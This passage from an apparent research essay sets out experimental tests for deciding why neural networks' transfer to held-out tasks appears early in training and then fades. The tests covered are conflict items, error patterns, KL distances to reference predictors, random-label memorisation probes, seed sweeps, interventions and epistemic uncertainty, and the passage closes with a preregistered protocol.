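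On the sceptical view, early scores should be high where the held-out tasks resemble the training tasks and low elsewhere. The other three views allow early success on most splits, and on new inputs too, if the general solution comes first. On the incomplete-memorisation view, the quality of that solution should also depend on how evenly the training tasks are spread. Changing the split cannot distinguish these views when the whole family of tasks shares a cue. In the first section's illustration, the cue gives the right answer three times in four on every task, so the early score is 75% whichever tasks the researcher holds out.

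### Conflict items and neutralised cues

A researcher can test whether a model relies on a shared cue by randomising the cue, or by using only conflict items, on which the cue gives the wrong answer. In the illustration, randomising the cue lowers the early model's score from 75% to 50%, and the early model scores 0% on conflict items. If *rs* = *y* on the held-out task, the finished model scores 100% on both tests.

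Removing the cue can give a very different result from randomising it. If we set *c* to 0, the model's output becomes *bh*, which has the right sign whenever *b* is above zero. When *b* is 0.05, the same checkpoint therefore scores 50% with a random cue and 100% with no cue. Randomising the cue shows what controls the model's answers, while removing it shows what the model can do with the product alone. A larger network may behave oddly without a cue, because every training example had one, so it's worth running both tests.

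Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained small networks to report the majority of 17 signs. The input also contained a stronger signal, which agreed with the answer about 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in testing. One network, trained with the Muon optimiser, scored 62.2% overall. It answered 99.0% of questions correctly when the signal agreed with the answer and 24.7% when it disagreed. Reversing only the signal changed 74.1% of the network's answers. Networks trained without the signal reached about 80%, so the 17 signs contained enough information to do much better.

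On another task, reversing the cue changed only 7.2% of the Muon network's answers. A low figure is good evidence only alongside high accuracy, because a model that always gives the same answer would score zero. Zhang and Liu tested checkpoints chosen for their validation accuracy, so their results illustrate the method but are not evidence about an early peak.

At such a peak, the sceptical view predicts chance accuracy with a random cue and below-chance accuracy on conflict items. The displacement view predicts success on both, followed by a fall in accuracy, as does the trade-off view if the general method is the simpler one. On the incomplete-memorisation view, the result depends on the kind of conflict. A model with a coarse estimate can follow examples that contradict the stored tasks, but a model with only a rough memory of fixed labels can't score above 50% when a researcher swaps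 the labels.

Researchers can neutralise only the cues they have thought of, so a model that passes these tests may still be relying on one they missed. Failure also doesn't show that a model has learned none of the rule. The illustrative model, for example, has already learned part of it while still failing every conflict item.

### Which mistakes the model makes

Two models with the same accuracy may make different mistakes, so the researcher should predict the wrong answer each method would give and choose questions on which those answers differ.

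In linear regression, this can be done quite precisely. The researcher keeps the examples fixed, varies the final input and fits a line to the predictions. The slope of that line is the model's estimate of the task. Turnbull and Simon use the same idea in their theory, where the relevant parts of a prediction are all proportional to the final input. The following measure then shows how far the estimate has moved towards the nearest training task:

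pull = (ŵ − w)·(v − w) / ‖v − w‖²

Here *w* is the true task, *v* is the nearest training task and *ŵ* is the model's estimate. A pull of 0 means no movement towards the nearest training task, and a pull of 1 means that the model has moved all the way. Applied to the earlier one-coefficient example, whose training tasks were 1 and −1, it gives these values:

| True coefficient | Memorising solution | Generalising solution | Constant times S |
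|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The constant-times-*S* predictor shrinks every estimate towards zero, the average of the training tasks. This moves the estimate away from the nearest training task when the true coefficient is 0.5, but towards it when the true coefficient is 2, which could look like partial memorisation. The test therefore works best on held-out tasks for which the average and the nearest training task lie in opposite directions from the true coefficient.

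On the incomplete-memorisation view, early estimates should shrink towards the average training task, and later estimates should move towards the nearest one. On the displacement view, the model should at first make the errors of the general method. For example, a modular-arithmetic model that relies on multiples should fail when none of its examples is a multiple of the question. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for the trade-off view, the model's answers should shift from matching the generalising solution to matching the memorising one. On the sceptical view, mistakes should follow the cue, as when Pythia repeats "John".

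A model that gives one method's answer on half the questions and the other method's answer on the rest can have a similar average error to a model that blends the two answers every time. Researchers therefore need to look at individual answers, but there may be few mistakes to study near the peak.

### Distance to reference predictors

When researchers can write down the memorising and generalising solutions, they can compare the model's complete predictions with both. Gibson and colleagues used four reference predictors to do this for their next-state task. Two are the counting and table-matching methods described earlier, and the other two are simpler versions that use only the frequency of each state.

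They measured the distance from each reference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For reference probabilities *p* and model probabilities *q*, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If a reference gives two possible states probabilities of 80% and 20%, a model that gives each 50% is at a distance of 0.19. A model that gives them 75% and 25% is at a distance of only 0.007. The overall distance is

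D = ½ (average KL on training tables) + ½ (average KL on new tables)

The test needs new tables because, on a long sequence from a training table, a predictor that counts well and one that memorises well give nearly the same probabilities. On a new table, the memorising predictor still selects from the tables it memorised, so their predictions differ.

Distances can mislead if the references are similar to each other. With many training tables, Gibson and colleagues' early models seemed close to both the simplest counting predictor and the simplest memorising one, because both predictors gave nearly equal probabilities to all the states. Researchers should therefore also report the distances between references.

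Training loss is another check. Gibson and colleagues treated a model as memorising once its training loss fell below that of the best general predictor, because a model could achieve such a loss only by using something specific to the training tables. This standard is strict, since even a slight advantage from the particular sample of tables would count as memorising. A model with a higher loss may still have memorised something.

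Closeness to the generalising solution is weaker evidence of a learned rule than it looks, because an early approximation of the memorising solution can also be close to it. In the one-coefficient example, with a true value of 0.5, the constant-times-*S* predictor is such an approximation. It estimates 0.44, which is 0.05 from the generalising solution's estimate and 0.56 from the memorising solution's. The researcher should add this approximation as a separate reference. Under Turnbull and Simon's theory, with eight coefficients and 16 examples, the degree-three version recovers on average 16/25, or 64%, of a new task when the training tasks average zero. A degree-five component can add about 21 percentage points without any memorising. A model that recovers nearly the whole task has therefore gone beyond the degree-three approximation, though not necessarily by forming a separate circuit.

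A close match between a model's outputs and those of a known procedure doesn't show that the model uses that procedure. Two procedures can agree on the usual test inputs and differ on unusual ones, so the comparison should include inputs unlike those in training. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager) disputes the common conclusion that transformers perform least-squares regression.

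The displacement, incomplete-memorisation and trade-off views can all predict that the model will first be close to the generalising solution and then move towards the memorising one. On the trade-off view, the timing of this move should also depend on how well each solution fits the data and how complex it is. The sceptical view predicts that the early model will be closest to a predictor that uses only the cue, so the comparison must also include one.

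### A random-label reference for memorisation

It is hard to know how much of a model's training accuracy comes from memory. Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, therefore measured memorisation by adding four random bits to each answer in the training set. Their transformers received two strings of five letters and had to fill in a 6 × 6 table of alignment scores. One rule produces every table, with each inner entry following from three neighbouring entries and a comparison of two letters. The rule doesn't help predict the random bits, which stayed the same throughout training, so the model could only memorise them.

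Early in learning, they found approximately

A_T ≈ A_V + A_R

where A_T is accuracy on the training tables, A_V is accuracy on new tables and A_R is accuracy on the random bits in training. For example, if a model gets 5% of new tables and 5% of the random bits right, it should get about 10% of the training tables right.

The relation cannot hold for long, because the rule and memory may both account for the same training example. If they succeed independently, the expected training accuracy is

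A_T = A_V + A_R − A_V A_R

If each is 5%, this gives 9.75%, close to the simple sum of 10%. If each is 60%, it gives 84%, while the simple sum is an impossible 120%. For this reason, So and colleagues call the relation a diagnostic for the beginning of learning, not an exact division of examples into learned and memorised. Guessing also matters at low levels. If a suffix counts as correct only when all four bits are right, a guesser scores about 6%.

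With small training sets, accuracy on the tables and on the random bits rose over similar periods, while accuracy on new tables stayed low. With larger sets, the models learned the full tables before the much shorter random suffixes. This is good evidence that they were using shared structure, since storing each answer separately would not have let them learn the tables first.

These were new examples of one task, so the method needs adapting for held-out tasks. A researcher could give each training task a random code and ask the model to produce it after seeing a few examples. Accuracy on the codes would measure how well the model recognises training tasks, which is the relevant kind of memorisation in regression. Both the displacement and incomplete-memorisation views predict that this accuracy will rise as transfer fades. The trade-off view predicts that it will rise later when there are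 more tasks to store. The sceptical view makes no clear prediction, because the early score could come from a cue whether or not the model recognises tasks.

Using the codes may also affect what they are meant to measure. Asking the model for a random code might speed up memorisation, as giving it each table's identity did in Gibson and colleagues' experiments. The researcher should therefore also train models without codes and check that transfer follows the same course.

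### Longer runs across task counts and seeds

Only further training can show whether an ability lasts. Researchers should vary the number of training tasks, repeat each condition with different random seeds, and continue training well past any peak in performance on unseen tasks.

Repeated runs are particularly important near a threshold. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on the same 94 tables, changing only the seed. Some reached the counting method quickly and others had not reached it after 50,000 steps, so a curve averaged over all the runs would describe neither group.

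How long the general phase lasts can also change abruptly with the number of tasks. Gibson and colleagues found that the time from the appearance of the counting method until memorisation overtook it grew roughly as

duration ∝ 1/(K₂ − K)²

Here *K* is the number of training tables, and the threshold K₂ is about 7,000. When *K* is close to K₂, halving the gap makes the general phase about four times as long. A model trained on slightly fewer than 7,000 tables might therefore seem permanently general in any run of practical length.

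Researchers also need a measure that can detect a fall in accuracy. So and colleagues record the first checkpoint at which accuracy reaches a threshold, and average these times over only the runs that reach it. This suits a study of learning speed, but it would miss transience, because a run still counts as having reached the threshold if the ability disappears at the next checkpoint. A study of early transfer should report the peak, its timing and the final score for every run, including those without a peak.

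On the trade-off view, the fall should come later when there are more training tasks. The incomplete-memorisation view also allows it to come later when the tasks' higher-order statistics are weaker, even if the number of tasks stays the same. The displacement view predicts no fall if the later method has no advantage. On the sceptical view, the fall depends on whether the model finds features that fit the training tasks better than the cue does, and whether those features mislead it on the held-out tasks.

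A fall in score that recurs across seeds is unlikely to be an accident, but its cause could still be unclear. Li and Sreedhar's story-trained model lost the same three skills in all five runs, which is consistent with losing either a rule or a cue. A score that stays high can also be misleading if the learning rate has dropped almost to zero, because the weights then barely change.

### Changing the model's components

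Researchers can test for separate mechanisms by disabling parts of the network, copying internal values between inputs, or preventing some weights from changing during training.

If the displacement view is right, disabling the general mechanism when transfer peaks should destroy transfer, and suppressing the mechanism that replaces it should preserve transfer. The incomplete-memorisation view does not require separate mechanisms, so the same components may support early transfer and later store the training tasks. The trade-off view implies little about individual components. If the sceptical view is right, disrupting the path that carries the cue should remove the early success without harming performance on questions where the cue is random.

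Gibson and colleagues tracked each layer's attention patterns and found that they changed at about the same time as the predictions. They also applied a simple decoder to the averaged summary in the memorising models, and it recovered the probabilities of the stored tables better than it recovered the transition probabilities. This agrees with the earlier patching experiment, in which they copied summaries between sequences.

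Researchers often assign a role to an attention head because removing it harms performance, its activity encodes the relevant information, and restoring that activity repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, explains that a head can meet all three conditions without being able to carry the computation into another prompt. Patching the activity into a different input is therefore a stronger test than removing and restoring it.

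A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Zhang and Liu trained networks on a task with 3,124 inputs, of which 3,044 were irrelevant to the answer. Ordinary training left accuracy near 50% on the hardest questions, which made up half the data. They compared two remedies. One was masking, which set the irrelevant inputs to zero, either in testing alone or in both training and testing. The other kept those inputs but froze their first-layer weights at their random starting values throughout training.

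| Training | Inputs at test | Momentum SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 50.2% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| Ordinary | Irrelevant inputs masked | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Irrelevant connections frozen | All | 70.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Irrelevant inputs masked | Irrelevant inputs masked | 83.1% | 79.7% | 72.8% |
| Irrelevant inputs masked | All | 77.1% | 70.5% | 70.9% |

Preventing the frozen networks from adapting to the inputs greatly improved what they learned, which shows that the inputs were the problem. A researcher who masked the inputs only after training might conclude otherwise. The failed mask also doesn't prove that the trained network contained no useful information, since a different final layer might have been able to use it.

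Testing one component at a time can miss such effects. The irrelevant inputs came in two groups, and freezing the connections from either group alone left accuracy near 50%, while freezing both improved it.

Freezing also has limits. It left 21,250 of the network's 800,514 weights free to change, and Zhang and Liu chose the learning rate and checkpoint separately for each condition. The results therefore show what a more restricted kind of training can produce, not what the original network already contained. Zhang and Liu also did not test the improved networks without the inputs that define the hardest rule, so they could not confirm how those networks solved the questions.

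### Predictive uncertainty as a further sign

All these tests except some of the internal ones require the right answers or a known reference. Qchohi and Rossi propose a sign that needs neither: how much a model's predictions change when its weights vary within the range that the training data leave plausible. They call this epistemic uncertainty and calculate it as

EU = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

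The entropy H is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all answers are equally likely. If half the sampled versions of a model predict one answer with certainty and half predict another with certainty, the first term is log 2, or 0.69, and the second is zero. If every version gives each of the two answers a probability of 50%, the predictions are still uncertain, but they are all the same, so the two terms are equal and the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

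In the modular-arithmetic experiments, epistemic uncertainty was much lower with 256 or 512 training tasks, where models also began to solve held-out tasks. During training, uncertainty peaked before accuracy rose, then collapsed. The researchers derived a similar order in a much simpler linear model, where a prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. Uncertainty peaks there when the excess loss is about 1.10ε, but the loss must fall almost ninefold from that point, to about ε/8, for the model to reach 95% accuracy.

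The same theory shows why low uncertainty cannot prove that a model has learned a rule. In the linear model, uncertainty depends on the probability of success. It is highest at 50% and low when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. A model that confidently applies a memorised task to a new one could therefore look as certain as a model with a general rule.

Uncertainty can also change for reasons other than learning. When Qchohi and Rossi replaced some example answers with random numbers, epistemic uncertainty rose by different amounts under their two estimation methods. They studied delayed generalisation, not the loss of transfer, and warn against extending the result too readily beyond their synthetic task. For now, changes in uncertainty are best used to choose which checkpoints to test more closely.

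### Why no finite test fixes a unique rule

Even if a model passes every test, its answers fit more than one rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the example of "quus", which equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit both addition and quus.

He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, found something similar in a machine trained to add binary numbers. After training on sums of up to ten symbols, it gave the right answers at those lengths but made errors on longer sums, more often in the higher digits. Training on sums of up to twenty symbols almost eliminated these errors. Machines trained this way added two 100-bit numbers exactly in at least 99.2% of cases, although their average scores at lengths from 41 to 500 were between 97.5% and 99.1%.

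More questions alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose a learner's decisions can depend on the position of a symbol, and no training or test input has more than 40 positions. We can construct a second learner that gives the same answers at positions 1 to 40 but different ones at position 41. No result on inputs this short can distinguish the two learners. Testing up to position 100 would only move the possible difference to position 101.

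Restricting what the learner can use allows stronger conclusions. He and Wu prove that finite experience can be enough for a learner that has a limited number of internal states and sees only whether things match, never their position or number. Such a learner meets a limited number of situations, so once it handles them all correctly, longer inputs contain no new ones. The conclusion depends on knowing how the learner works as well as on its test scores.

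Their shift test checks whether answers depend on position, without using long inputs. They gave some machines a count of the steps taken, then added a constant to that count while leaving the symbols unchanged. On modular arithmetic with inputs of 31 to 40 symbols, this changed 33% to 55% of the answers, and the same machines scored only 29% to 67% at length 500. On three other tasks, including reversing a string, at most 0.05% of the answers changed, and the machines made no errors at length 500. Tests on short inputs can therefore be very informative when they target a specific way a rule might fail.

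The same reasoning applies when tasks differ in their coefficients instead of their length. Testing on new tasks from the training distribution would never reveal the limits of the specialised solution in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. To test a claim about the whole task space, a researcher also has to sample the parts not covered in training. Even then, the results support the rule only for the kinds of variation tested.

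### Choosing tests and fixing decisions in advance

The table gives what each view most naturally predicts. The views can overlap, since a general circuit might form first because it is simpler.

| Test | General method displaced | Incomplete memorisation | Fit against complexity | No general rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several splits | Early success on most splits | Early success, affected by the spread of training tasks | Early success if the general method is simpler | Uneven scores, unless all tasks share the cue |
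| Conflict items | Above chance, then a fall | Depends on whether examples or fixed labels conflict | Above chance early if the general method is simpler | Below chance at the early peak |
| Error patterns | Errors of the general method, then of its successor | Towards the average task, then the nearest | From generalising answers to memorising ones | Errors follow the cue |
| Reference distances | Near the general method, then its successor | Near a truncated memoriser, then the full one | A shift whose timing depends on fit and complexity | Near a cue-based predictor |
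| Random labels | Memorisation rises as transfer fades | Memorisation rises as transfer fades | Later memorisation with more tasks | No clear prediction |
| Longer runs | Lasts if the successor has no advantage | Fades later if higher-order statistics are weak | Fades later with more tasks | Depends on what replaces the cue |
| Interventions | Separate mechanisms | Separate mechanisms not required | No specific prediction | Disrupting the cue removes early success |

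Conflict items are the best starting point for deciding whether a general rule is needed to explain an early score. Error patterns and a truncated reference can support the incomplete-memorisation view, but showing that one mechanism replaced another requires interventions.

A minimum protocol requires the researcher to fix the following before seeing any held-out scores:

1. The family of tasks that the claim covers, the chance level for each task, and the cues to randomise or put in conflict with the rule.
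2. Several random divisions into training tasks, tasks for choosing a checkpoint and tasks for the final test. The final test should have at least six unrelated tasks, because five cannot reach the usual significance threshold in the sign test described earlier, and should use both familiar and new inputs.
3. The numbers of training tasks, the random seeds, the checkpoint times and a stopping rule, such as training for ten times as long as the selection score took to peak.
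4. The smallest score above chance that will count as success and the smallest drop that will count as a loss, with an allowance for variation between tasks and runs.

In each run, the researcher uses the selection tasks to choose the peak checkpoint, then scores that checkpoint and the last one on the final tasks. If the peak score disappears when the cue is random, the result supports only transfer from that cue. If the score stays high on conflict items and new inputs, it is evidence of a rule at the peak for the tasks and cues tested. If the score later drops by more than the chosen margin while training performance is maintained, the transfer was temporary, whether or not a rule produced it. If the score does not drop that far, the researcher can say that the ability lasted to the end of the run, but should name any part of the task family that the final test left out.
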